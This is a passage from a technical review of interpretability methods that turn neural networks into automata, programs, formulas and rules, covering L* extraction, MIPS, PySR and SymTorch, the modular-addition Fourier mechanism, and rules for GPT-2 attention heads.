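3. If the network contradicts the L\* automaton on either string, that string is a counterexample.
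4. If the network agrees with the L\* automaton on both, the region has lumped together two vectors that the network treats differently. A small classifier splits the region, and the search starts again.
5. If the search ends without a conflict, accept the L\* automaton.

Every counterexample found this way is real, and every state in the final automaton is supported by the network's outputs. But the two automata can agree and both differ from the network, so acceptance doesn't prove that the final automaton is correct. In at least one case, the method accepted a two-state automaton for a network trained on a five-state language, which lowered the average output match in its group of three networks to about 93 per cent.

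Weiss and colleagues' method recovered the right automaton for each of the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages over 0 and 1, in under two seconds. They also tested it on 54 networks trained on random five- and ten-state languages, with a limit of 30 seconds per network. It accepted an automaton for exactly the intended language in 36 cases. On some of the ten-state networks, the grid method did not finish within 1,000 seconds, and its partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

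### Errors behind perfect test scores

The method's most useful results came from networks that it could not reduce to a small automaton. Weiss and colleagues trained three networks to recognise simple email addresses, flat lists in the JSON data format, and strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order among letters. All three scored 100 per cent on their training data and on 2,000 test strings. Two more networks learned round brackets interspersed with letters. Each made no errors on about 44,700 training strings and scored at least 99.9 per cent on a separate check. The table shows the extractions after 400 seconds for the first three networks and for the bracket network that used gated recurrent units (GRUs), a relative of the LSTM.

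| Network trained on | Strings it wrongly accepts | Extracted automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | `25.net`, `5x.nem` | 134 states, close to chance on training strings |
| JSON lists | `[S,,` and `[0,F` | 441 states, no mismatch on sampled strings |
| Digits in order | a string of five symbols without 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 118 states, output match above 99.9% |
| Brackets (GRU) | a string with unbalanced brackets | brackets up to about depth 8, 99.98% output match on training strings |

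The email network makes obvious mistakes. It misclassifies `25.net`, which has no @ sign, and the search found that string in under two seconds. The network could still get a perfect test score because, by the rule of three, 2,000 correct answers only limit the error rate to about 0.15 per cent on the distribution that produced the test strings. Half of those strings were valid addresses and the rest were altered valid addresses, so short strings with no @ were probably rare. Random sampling had the same 400-second limit as the search and found no counterexample beyond the one it started with.

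Sampling also did badly on brackets. When random strings replaced the partition, L\* reached a nesting depth of only two for the GRU network and three for the LSTM, and the automata matched the networks on 87 and 94 per cent of the training strings, respectively. Unbalanced strings far outnumber balanced ones, so random sampling rarely finds a counterexample to a crude automaton that rejects nearly everything. With the partition, the search went one nesting level deeper with each counterexample until it found the GRU network's error.

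Six states are enough to recognise the JSON lists correctly, but L\* creates separate states only when the network's outputs distinguish them. Any automaton that matches this network on every string therefore needs at least 441 states, so a better extraction method would not have found a small one. The network had learned something far more complicated than its test score suggested.

### Whose states are they?

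Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1994) that extracted automata can be illusions. In automata theory, two states are equivalent only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Extraction methods at the time grouped state vectors that were close together, but nearby vectors can lead to very different outputs later. Kolen ran a three-unit network from 1,000 starting points within a distance of 0.01 of each other. All the runs gave the same output after ten steps but not after 17, and by step 50 they had spread over the whole region where the network's states settle. However finely the state space of such a network is divided, a single cell will contain vectors that lead to different outputs. An extracted machine will then seem to move at random between states, even though the network is deterministic.

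Kolen's other argument is that a system's apparent complexity depends on how the observer divides its states into regions. In his example, an observer watches a dot on a spinning wheel and, at regular intervals, writes r if the dot is to the right of a line and l if it is to the left. This gives runs of r's followed by runs of l's, and the lengths of the two runs differ by at most one. The sequences from wheels of many speeds together form a context-free language that no finite automaton can recognise. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the same wheels produce a language that even a machine with a stack cannot recognise.

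Refinement by counterexample resolves much of Kolen's objection. Weiss and colleagues split a region when two vectors in it lead to different outputs after the same further input, which is Kolen's criterion for different states. They use the partition only to find counterexamples. L\* builds the automaton from the network's accept and reject outputs, which the observer has less freedom to choose than the boundaries of a partition.

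However, the observer still decides to look for a finite automaton. If a network's states keep drifting apart, there may be no small automaton to find, and the method will produce larger and larger ones until time runs out. Kolen accepted that none of this matters to an engineer who wants an automaton and will throw the network away. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) has this aim, and changes the architecture and training of recurrent networks so that clustering their states yields accurate transducers (automata that also write output).

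Interchange interventions provide less evidence than usual about whether the automaton's states are really in the network when the network is recurrent. Copying the whole state vector from a run on $u$ into a run on another string, with the symbols $s$ still to be read, makes the network give its ordinary output for $us$. An automaton that matches the network on every string therefore passes every such test. Only interventions on part of the state, such as a single unit, could show how the network stores the information.

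There is also evidence that some networks become finite automata. According to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Casey proved in 1996 that a recurrent network that robustly learns a regular language must organise its state space to correspond to that language's automaton. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, observed this during training. They trained a 100-unit network on parity, which is the even-number-of-a's language written in 0s and 1s, using all sequences of up to ten symbols. After each pass through the data, they extracted an automaton by treating two sequences as the same state when the network gave them the same internal vector.

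At first the automaton grew into a tree with a separate branch for each training sequence, so the network had in effect memorised the answers. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Once enough had merged for every transition to lead back to an existing state, the error fell at all sequence lengths at the same time, and the network stayed accurate on sequences of up to 10,000 symbols. The final automaton had many redundant states, but merging them left the familiar two states.

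Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by continuity. If two sequences require the same future outputs and their vectors are close, moving one vector towards the other often reduces the error fastest. Across their experiments, 103,460 pairs of vectors merged, and every pair agreed on all future outputs. When there was too little training data or the initial weights were too large, the states did not merge, and the network fitted its training data perfectly but performed at chance on sequences of 100 symbols. In this setting, the extracted automaton showed whether a network had learned the rule or memorised examples, which its training score could not show.

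### Counting without a limit

Even a perfect extraction method cannot describe every recurrent network with a finite automaton, because no finite automaton can recognise round brackets nested to any depth. Suppose one with $n$ states could. There are $n+1$ strings of 0 to $n$ opening brackets, so at least two of them, with $i$ and $j$ brackets, must lead to the same state. If $i$ closing brackets are then added to each, the automaton must accept both results or reject both. Only the first is balanced, so the automaton is wrong about one of them.

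This is why L\* produced a series of automata for the bracket networks, each one level deeper than the last. The single-unit LSTM that learned to count brackets can be described much more briefly as a counter. To match it on all valid strings of up to 100 symbols, an automaton needs at least 51 states, one for each depth from 0 to 50, and its transition table doesn't imply that a state for depth 51 would follow the same pattern. In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén describe recurrent networks that learned to predict context-free and even context-sensitive languages, and point out that such networks can generalise in ways that finite automata cannot.

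A network on a digital computer technically has finitely many states, because it stores each number in a fixed number of bits. But 50 numbers of 32 bits each allow $2^{1600}$ combinations, so the automaton would be too large to read.

### From states to Python

A program can replace a long list of states with a few variables and a rule for updating them. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) automates this replacement with a method called MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis). MIPS first searches for the smallest recurrent network that solves a task with perfect test accuracy. It then simplifies the weights while leaving the outputs nearly or exactly unchanged, and looks for bits or whole numbers in the state vectors.

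Integers appear in the network's states as a regular lattice. If a one-unit network takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, each value equals $1.5k + 0.2$ with $k$ = 1, 2, 4 or 5. Michaud and colleagues' integer autoencoder replaces each value with its $k$. In several dimensions, it looks for a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$ such that each state is $h = Ak + b$ for a list of integers $k$. Bits appear as clusters of states, four for two bits and eight for three. Once the states are discrete, lookup tables describe the whole network, and symbolic regression, a search for short formulas, turns the tables into Python.

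For the addition of two binary numbers, the state vectors formed four clusters, which MIPS read as two bits $a$ and $b$. With $c$ and $d$ for the next digits of the two numbers, it found

$$a' = b \oplus c \oplus d, \qquad b' = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } b+c+d > 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. This is the school method of adding column by column: $a$ is the digit to write down and $b$ is the carry. Michaud and colleagues then translated the program into Dafny, a language for formal verification, and proved it correct for all ten-digit inputs. The proof covers the program, while the evidence that the network does the same still comes from tests.

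Some of the programs are harder to read. One program for summing the last five numbers updates five variables with constants such as 190, 472 and 480, and readers need some algebra to see what it computes.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 small tasks, meaning that its program gave the right answer every time. In January 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30, but it failed on 13 that MIPS solved, including parity. GPT-4 Turbo saw only one input list with its output list and had three attempts, whereas MIPS could draw on a network trained on many examples. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest, and Michaud and colleagues never meant it to show that MIPS was better than language models at writing programs. Neither method solved the remaining 19 tasks, which included balanced brackets, even though the network that learned that task had a single number as its state.

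Michaud and colleagues trace the failures to two main causes. Sometimes noise put a few wrong integers in a lookup table, so no short formula fitted it. In other cases, such as finding the most common number in a list, the network computed with continuous quantities, so there were no discrete states to find.

Both problems are likely to get worse in larger networks, where the search also takes far more computation. To decide which cluster stands for which combination of bits, MIPS tries every assignment, of which there are 24 for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. Its brute-force search for integer formulas stops at six symbols. MIPS also selects the smallest network that can do the task, whereas someone studying an existing model can't choose its size. The journal version, *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), calls the method a proof of concept and leaves larger networks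 and transformers to future work.

Automaton extraction has also made progress on large alphabets. An ordinary automaton needs a transition for every state and symbol, and these can't be listed one by one when the inputs are vectors of real numbers. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, extract lattice automata, which can handle very large or infinite alphabets. However, they too begin their evaluation with the Tomita grammars.

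Transformers pose a more basic problem, because they have no single state that they update from one symbol to the next. Van Rossem and Saxe looked for merging states in a one-layer transformer that was learning modular subtraction. They found a clear pattern in its attention weights but not in its internal vectors. How a transformer could build an algorithm from such mergers remains an open question.

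## Equations that stand in for network components

Finite automata suit networks whose internal states fall into separate groups. Many networks compute with quantities that vary smoothly, such as forces or angles, which a formula describes more naturally. A researcher can search for a formula that fits a component's recorded inputs and outputs, or derive one from the weights.

### Searching for a formula

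Ordinary regression fits the constants of an equation whose form is chosen in advance, such as a straight line. Symbolic regression also searches for the form. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, an open-source program that does this by imitating natural selection. PySR stores each formula as a tree, with operations at the internal nodes and variables or constants at the leaves. By default, a formula's complexity is its number of nodes, so $3.2 + x$ has complexity 3.

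1. Start several populations of small random formulas.
2. Draw a few formulas from a population and, in most cases, pick the fittest. Fitness depends on accuracy, with a penalty for complexities that are already common in the population.
3. Copy the winner and change the copy at random, for example by swapping an operation or exchanging a branch with another formula. The result takes the place of the oldest formula in the population.
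4. From time to time, simplify the formulas algebraically and tune their constants.
5. Keep a record of the most accurate formula found at each complexity.

Finding the best formula is NP-hard even with few variables, so the search may miss it. PySR returns a trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, of formulas ranging from short and inaccurate to long and accurate. The table shows part of a curve from *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026), which fitted formulas to one output of a network component that had learned how particles affect each other under an inverse-square force. $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the horizontal and vertical separations of two particles, $r$ is the distance between them, and $m_2$ is the mass of the particle exerting the force. The table omits constant factors and an added 0.08.

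| Complexity | Formula | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $\Delta x / r^3$ | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
| 14 | $m_2\,\Delta x / r^3$ | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | $m_2(\Delta x + \Delta y)/r^3$ | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | $m_2(\Delta x + 0.59\,\Delta y)/r^3$ | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
| 20 | $(m_2 + 0.06)(\Delta x + 0.59\,\Delta y)/r^3$ | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

The score measures how much accuracy each added node buys compared with the previous formula on the curve:

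$$\text{score}_j = -\frac{\log(\text{error}_j / \text{error}_{j-1})}{\text{complexity}_j - \text{complexity}_{j-1}}.$$

PySR picks the formula with complexity 18, which has the highest score by a small margin. That formula has the right form, since $\Delta x/r^3$ is the inverse square $1/r^2$ times $\Delta x/r$, the horizontal component of the direction.

The rule sometimes selects an unexpected formula. Tan and colleagues also fitted formulas to the answers that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, gave when adding two three-digit numbers. The correct formula, $x_0 + x_1$, was on the curve, but the rule selected a longer one containing a sine and two reciprocals. Tan and colleagues interpret the extra terms as systematic errors in the model's arithmetic. A handful of unrelated mistakes could also produce such terms, and testing the formula on new sums would help show which explanation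 is right.

### A formula that outdid its network

In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) applied symbolic regression to graph networks, which suit systems of interacting objects. For every pair of particles, one small network takes their properties and outputs a list of numbers called a message. Each particle's incoming messages are added together, and a second small network turns the sum into the particle's acceleration. Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, because the forces on a particle add up and the total determines its acceleration.

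This design does not require the messages to equal forces. When each message had 100 numbers, the true forces explained at most 3.6 per cent of the variance in the numbers that varied most. Cranmer and colleagues then added a penalty on message size during training, which pushes most of the numbers towards zero. With this penalty, the true forces explained at least 97.7 per cent of the variance for springs and for two power laws, but almost none for charged particles. Limiting each message to as many numbers as there are spatial dimensions worked for charged particles too.

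For particles joined by springs, symbolic regression on one message component gave a formula that, apart from rounding and a tiny constant, can be rearranged as

$$(0.60\,\Delta x + 1.36\,\Delta y)\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right).$$

A spring of natural length 1 pulls with a force proportional to $r - 1$ along the line between the particles, so this is the true force measured along a slanted axis. Fitting each small network separately also makes the search much easier. With a billion candidate formulas for each of two functions, a joint search must cover $10^{18}$ combinations, while separate searches cover two billion formulas in total.

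A fitted formula can also show which computations each part of a network performs. When Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment, the formulas for the two power laws did not include the mass of the particle receiving the force. A gravitational force depends on both masses, but the acceleration it causes does not depend on the receiver's mass. The messages therefore seem to have carried accelerations, so the second network would only have had to pass on their sum. The network's predictions would have been the same if the messages had carried forces.

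Cranmer and colleagues then turned to a problem with no known formula. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and they trained a graph network to predict how much denser than average the matter around a halo is, using data from a simulation of 215,854 halos. From the network they extracted

$$\hat\delta = a + \frac{S}{b + cM}, \qquad S = \sum_{j} \frac{k + M_j}{p + (q\,d_j)^{s}},$$

where $\hat\delta$ is the predicted excess density, $M$ is the halo's own mass, $M_j$ and $d_j$ are the mass and distance of each neighbouring halo, and the remaining lower-case letters are constants. The formula's average error was 0.0882, against 0.121 for a formula designed by hand.

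To test generalisation, they removed the halos with $\delta$ above 1, a fifth of the total, and repeated the whole procedure on the rest. The search found a formula of the same form, and they fitted its constants to the remaining halos. The dense halos they had removed were therefore out of distribution for both the network and the formula.

| | Average error, remaining halos | Average error, dense halos |
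|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

This is an excellent result for an astronomer, but the formula describes the network poorly on the dense halos, another case of the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. The network's average error there is 0.142 and the formula's is 0.0892, so their predictions must differ by at least 0.05 on average, and anyone who used the formula to forecast the network's errors would expect far smaller ones. The last step of the method favours accuracy over fidelity because it fits the constants to the simulation data instead of the network's outputs. The network's main contribution was to split the problem into parts small enough to search.

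Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, report the opposite case. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it could predict the paths of planets accurately, even in solar systems outside its training data. They then trained it further on a small set of force vectors and applied symbolic regression to its force predictions. The resulting laws of gravity made no physical sense and differed from one subset of the data to another. To the extent that they fit the predictions, though, they describe the further-trained network better than Newton's law does. They are only indirect evidence of how the original transformer predicted orbits.

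### Running a network with formulas inside it

Tan and colleagues' software, SymTorch, records the inputs and outputs of a chosen component, fits a formula to each output with PySR, and replaces the component with the formulas. The rest of the network can then continue training.

One test used the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions are chaotic. The network took ten numbers at a time as input, each a fixed random mixture of the three underlying variables. A linear layer compressed them to three, an MLP predicted how fast these three were changing, and the inverse of the linear layer converted the answer back to ten numbers. Replacing the MLP with three formulas raised the mean squared error from 8.18 to 15.65. Training the linear layer further, with the formulas fixed, lowered the error to 12.66, which reversed about 40 per cent of the increase. All three errors are tiny compared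 with the data's variance of about 8,600.

Those test points came from the same long trajectory as the training data. On 200 new trajectories with random starting points, both versions with formulas had much lower errors than the original network. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting by the MLP. As in the dark matter example, the formulas left out some of what the network had learned. The further training again weakens the link to the original network, because the formulas now receive different inputs than the MLP did.

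Tan and colleagues also replaced MLP layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 28 layers. Each MLP has 1,536 inputs and 1,536 outputs, far too many for symbolic regression, so they kept only the 32 directions in which the inputs varied most and the 8 in which the outputs varied most, and fitted eight formulas per layer. They measured performance by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model that always split its probability evenly between ten tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. The original model's perplexity was 10.79. The table shows how much perplexity rose, without further training, when they replaced the MLP layers that mattered least. In the "compression only" column, the real MLPs still run, but on the reduced inputs and outputs.

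| Layers changed | Formulas | Compression only | MLPs deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 |

Replacing a single layer's MLP with formulas does about four-fifths as much damage as deleting it. Compression alone does nearly the same damage as the formulas, so most of the loss comes from discarding directions. The exceptions are the first two layers, where the formulas add damage of their own. On validation text, replacing the first layer's MLP raised perplexity by 107, of which compression accounts for 90. Replacing the second layer's raised it by 1,982, of which compression accounts for less than 5, so the formulas caused nearly all of that rise.

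The practical benefit is speed, which increases by 2.4 per cent with formulas in one layer and by 29 per cent with formulas in ten. The formulas explain little about the language model. Their variables are 32 directions that nobody has interpreted, and perplexity measures how well the altered model predicts text, not whether it makes the same predictions as the original.

### A formula worked out from the weights

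Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, started from the weights instead. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 113. The network gives each possible answer $c$ a score, or logit, and chooses the highest. They found that the logits are approximately

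$$\text{logit}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a + b - c)\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113},$$

with just five frequencies, $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

A smaller modulus shows why this works. Modulo 7, $5 + 4$ is 2. If $a = 5$, $b = 4$ and $c = 2$, then $a + b - c$ is 7, and multiplying it by $w_k = 2\pi k/7$ gives the angle $2\pi k$. This is a whole number of turns, so the cosine is 1 at every frequency. Wrong answers give smaller values, as the table shows for two frequencies with both coefficients set to 1.

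| $c$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to rank the right answer first, but adding a second increases its lead from 0.38 to 1.60. The extra frequencies matter more modulo 113. At $k = 14$, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, but at $k = 35$ the same wrong answer scores −0.990.

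The network gets to the formula in three stages:

1. The embedding turns each number into a point on a circle, with coordinates $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$. Modulo 7 with $k = 1$, the number 5 lies five sevenths of the way round.
2. The attention heads and the MLP add the angles, using $\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$ and the matching identity for the sine. Four more sevenths make one full turn and two sevenths, the position of the number 2.
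3. The output weights compute $\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$, which equals $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, and add the results for all frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues found that the weights are periodic. They decomposed the matrix that maps the MLP's neurons to the logits into waves. Ten of these, a sine and a cosine at each of the five frequencies, reproduced the matrix to within 0.55 per cent. Along the matching directions, $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$ explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the MLP's activity. The form of the formula therefore comes from the weights, but Nanda and colleagues fitted the coefficients $\alpha_k$ to the logits.

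Each term corresponds to something inside the network, so the researchers could test the terms by intervention. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's output raised it from 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of random guessing. Keeping only the key frequencies in the logits lowered the loss by 70 per cent. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same formula with other frequencies.

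The formula explains 95 per cent of the variance in the logits, and replacing the logits with it cuts the loss to about a fifth. Like the dark-matter formula, it does better at the task than its network. The two differ only in how confident they are, which does not affect output match. Neither made a mistake on any of the roughly 8,900 test pairs, since a single wrong answer would have put the average loss above 0.00007, and both losses are below that.

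The account did not explain how the MLP adds the angles. This requires multiplying cosines, which a single ReLU neuron cannot do. Nanda and colleagues showed that 433 of the 512 neurons behave much like products of waves at a single frequency, while the other 79 did not fit this pattern well. They did not show how the 433 neurons together produce the right result.

### The MLP as numerical integration

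In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) answered this for a simpler network that adds modulo 59 and whose attention heads always give both numbers equal weight. Networks of this type follow a slightly different formula from the one above, and a later section compares the two. Attention averages the two points on the circle, which gives a vector at the angle halfway between them, $w(a+b)/2$. The MLP then has to double that angle.

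Each neuron has a main frequency and a phase $\varphi$, an offset on the circle. Apart from a scale factor, it computes $\mathrm{ReLU}[\cos(w(a+b)/2 + \varphi)]$, and its output weight for answer $c$ is proportional to $\cos(wc + 2\varphi)$. The phases of the neurons are spread roughly evenly round the circle, so adding up their contributions approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b) + \varphi\right)\right]\cos(wc + 2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

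The MLP works much as students do when they estimate the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, and the size of the neuron's weights affects the rectangle's width. The sum contains the cosine that the network needs, even though no neuron multiplies anything.

Measured over every input, the sum differs from the integral by only 3 to 5 per cent. Yip and colleagues also used the account to prove an upper bound on this error from the weights alone, and got 48 to 70 per cent. A bound below 100 per cent is not trivial, so the account captures something real, but the bound is more than ten times the measured error, which shows how much is still missing. They attribute the gap to the uneven spacing of the rectangles, whose errors partly cancel in a way that they could not compute efficiently.

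The integral also did not fully predict the logits. When $a$ and $b$ lie on opposite sides of the circle, their average is near the centre and gives hardly any direction, so the logits at that frequency should shrink by the factor $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$. But a formula with this factor explained only 86 per cent of the variance in the logits, compared with 98 per cent for one without it. Yip and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a weaker wave that most neurons carry at twice their main frequency. This second wave favours the right answer most strongly when the main wave is weak.

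The account was tested on 151 networks trained from different random starting points, and it describes most but not all of them. In 100 of the networks, each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency. In those 100, the sum came within 10 per cent of the integral for 82 per cent of the frequencies in use.

ReLU is the sum of $x/2$ and $|x|/2$, and the $x/2$ part contributes nothing to the integral. Only the part that has the same value at $x$ and $-x$ contributes, so other functions with such a part should work too. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that a trained two-layer network keeps perfect accuracy when a broad class of other functions replaces ReLU at test time. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU layer with random, evenly distributed phases gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the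 number of neurons grows. The proof assumes that each neuron has a single frequency, but training does not always produce this, as *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows for a network with only one neuron.

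## Rules and code for the attention heads of language models

The formulas for modular addition take numbers as inputs, but for networks that process pictures or words, researchers more often write rules about which objects or words are present. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) wrote such rules for single neurons of an image classifier. They marked the places in a set of images where a neuron's activation was among its highest 0.5 per cent, and compared these with areas that people had labelled with concepts such as "water" and "blue". A search then combined the concepts with AND, OR and NOT, keeping the ten best formulas at each length. A formula's score was the area shared by its region and the neuron's, divided by the total area the two regions covered. One neuron's formula was (water OR river) AND NOT blue.

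Longer formulas fitted better, but still not well. The mean overlap rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. If a neuron and its formula picked out areas of equal size, an overlap of 0.099 would mean that they shared only 18 per cent of each area. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, object that such formulas cover only a neuron's highest activations. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) found that when the labelled concepts overlapped, 10 to 40 per cent of the explanations the search had produced were not the best available.

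Neurons can also serve as the conditions in rules about a network's final output. In *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025) treat a condition as true when a neuron's activation exceeds a threshold. They record every combination of true and false that examples of a class produce, and join these combinations with OR. For ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, this gave an average of 236 combinations per class. The rules classified 71.27 per cent of images correctly and the network 76.13 per cent, which only shows that the output match lies between 47 and 95 per cent. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, the accuracies were 89.38 and 97.64 per cent, so the output match was between 87 and 92 per cent. The rules for each digit contained about 1,640 combinations, roughly one for every four training images, so they are closer to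 a record of past cases than to a rule.

### Skip-grams, absences and counts

In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) derived rules for attention heads from the weights. Three of them had earlier designed the restricted transformers that convert into Python programs. They studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every head, then looked for rules describing when each of the resulting features is active.

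Let $x_i$ be the vector that the head receives at position $i$. Another sparse autoencoder splits it into input features,

$$x_i \approx \sum_k f_k(x_i)\, d_k,$$

where $f_k(x_i)$ is the activation of feature $k$ and $d_k$ is its direction. The head averages the values at all positions up to $t$ with its attention weights $a_{t,i}$. For an output feature with direction $u$, the activation at position $t$ is therefore

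$$g_t = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i} \sum_k f_k(x_i)\, v_k\Big), \qquad v_k = d_k^\top W_V^\top u.$$

The value score $v_k$ measures how much input feature $k$ raises the output feature when the head attends to it, or lowers it if the score is negative. The attention weights break down in a similar way:

$$a_{t,i} \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{q,k} f_q(x_t)\, f_k(x_i)\, s_{q,k}\Big), \qquad s_{q,k} = d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_k.$$

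The attention score $s_{q,k}$ measures how strongly feature $q$ at the current position makes the head attend to earlier positions with feature $k$. The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ produce the head's queries, keys and values. In the first layer, input features can be matched to particular tokens, so the scores can be translated into statements about words.

A skip-gram rule pairs a key feature that has a positive value score with a query feature that attends to it. One first-layer feature is active on the word "then" if "If" occurs earlier, whatever comes between them. The value score of "If" is 0.139, and its attention score with "then" is 0.132.

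An absence rule applies when a third word can switch a feature off. Another first-layer feature is active on "com" when "://" occurs earlier, so it marks the ends of web addresses, but it stays inactive if the text also contains "twitter". From "com", the head attends more strongly to "twitter" (attention score 0.097) than to "://" (0.079). The value score is 0.119 for "://" and −0.007 for "twitter". Suppose that both features have an activation of 1 and that "://" gets 60 per cent of the attention. Then "://" contributes 0.6 × 0.119 = 0.071. If "twitter" takes half of that attention, the total drops to 0.3 × 0.119 − 0.3 × 0.007 = 0.034. Almost all of the drop comes from the diverted attention rather than the negative score.

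Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. This works poorly for discovering absence rules, because the feature is inactive on the texts that would reveal them.

Counting rules depend on how often a word occurs. Friedman and colleagues found a few in the first layer, including one for a feature whose activation tends to be higher when "games" appears several times. A head can count by attending equally to the start marker and to each occurrence of "games". The total share of attention on "games" is then a half for one occurrence, two thirds for two and three quarters for three.

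Matching brackets requires this kind of rule. Any skip-gram over single symbols that matches `()` also matches `(()`, because both strings contain the same two symbols and end in a closing bracket. Only the second string has an unclosed bracket. Yao and colleagues' hand-designed head can tell the two apart by averaging +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one. Friedman and colleagues mention it as an example of the more elaborate arithmetic that attention can do by combining values.

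### A hundred rules per feature

The input autoencoder has 24,576 features, so each output feature has about 604 million possible key-query feature pairs. Friedman and colleagues narrow these down as follows.

1. Keep the 100 key features with the highest value scores.
2. For each of them, keep the 100 query features with the highest attention scores, which leaves 10,000 pairs.
3. Rank the pairs, either by multiplying the two scores or by calculating how sensitive the output feature is to each pair on a small sample of text.
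4. Join the top pairs with OR. The resulting description predicts that the output feature is active if, for any pair on the list, the query feature is active on the current token and the key feature is active there or earlier.

About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. A list that long can still be easy to understand. For example, one feature is active in texts about driving, and its rules pair words like "vehicle" and "truck" with words like "sober", "cruise" and "seat". Each pair works independently of the others, so a reader can read them one at a time.

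The fit is worse in later layers, where features also need more rules. Friedman and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder's features may be part of the problem. Rules in later layers are also harder to put into words, because an input feature may itself stand for a pattern that earlier heads detected. Replacing such a feature with its own rules produces longer patterns, such as one word followed by a second and then a third. This method has to ignore the MLP layers between the attention layers.

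To find absence rules, Friedman and colleagues took the best pair for each output feature and looked for a distractor, a key feature that attracts more attention than the one in the pair and has a negative value score. One passage of their paper says that over a quarter of first-layer features have a distractor, while another says over a third. The share grows in later layers, and they report distractors for most features overall.

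A distractor found in the weights affects only texts that contain it. Between 5 and 25 per cent of the examples that contained a feature's skip-gram also contained its distractor. For first-layer features, Friedman and colleagues also added the distractor to the beginning of texts that normally activate the feature. The activation fell further with each added copy, up to four. Since nothing else in the text had changed, this is good evidence that the distractor does suppress the feature.

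### An easy test

The evidence that skip-grams describe most features well is weaker, because the test left out the difficult cases. For each feature, Friedman and colleagues collected the 100 texts, out of 50,000, that activated it most, and 100 random texts that did not activate it. (They give 150 for each in their appendix.) They used part of this set to select rules and the rest to test them. The test therefore contained no weak or middling activations, and very few texts that resemble the active ones but do not activate the feature.

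For the "If" and "then" feature, a cruder rule, "active on every 'then'", would make almost no mistakes on this test, because a randomly chosen token is hardly ever "then". The cruder rule would fail on a sentence such as "we then went home", but the random texts are unlikely to include one. The test also can't measure what absence rules would add, because only a random text containing a Twitter address would reveal the error in a skip-gram that doesn't account for "twitter". Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their test favours recall (the share of active cases that a rule identifies) over precision (the share of its positive predictions that are right). A fairer test would draw examples from the whole range of activations.

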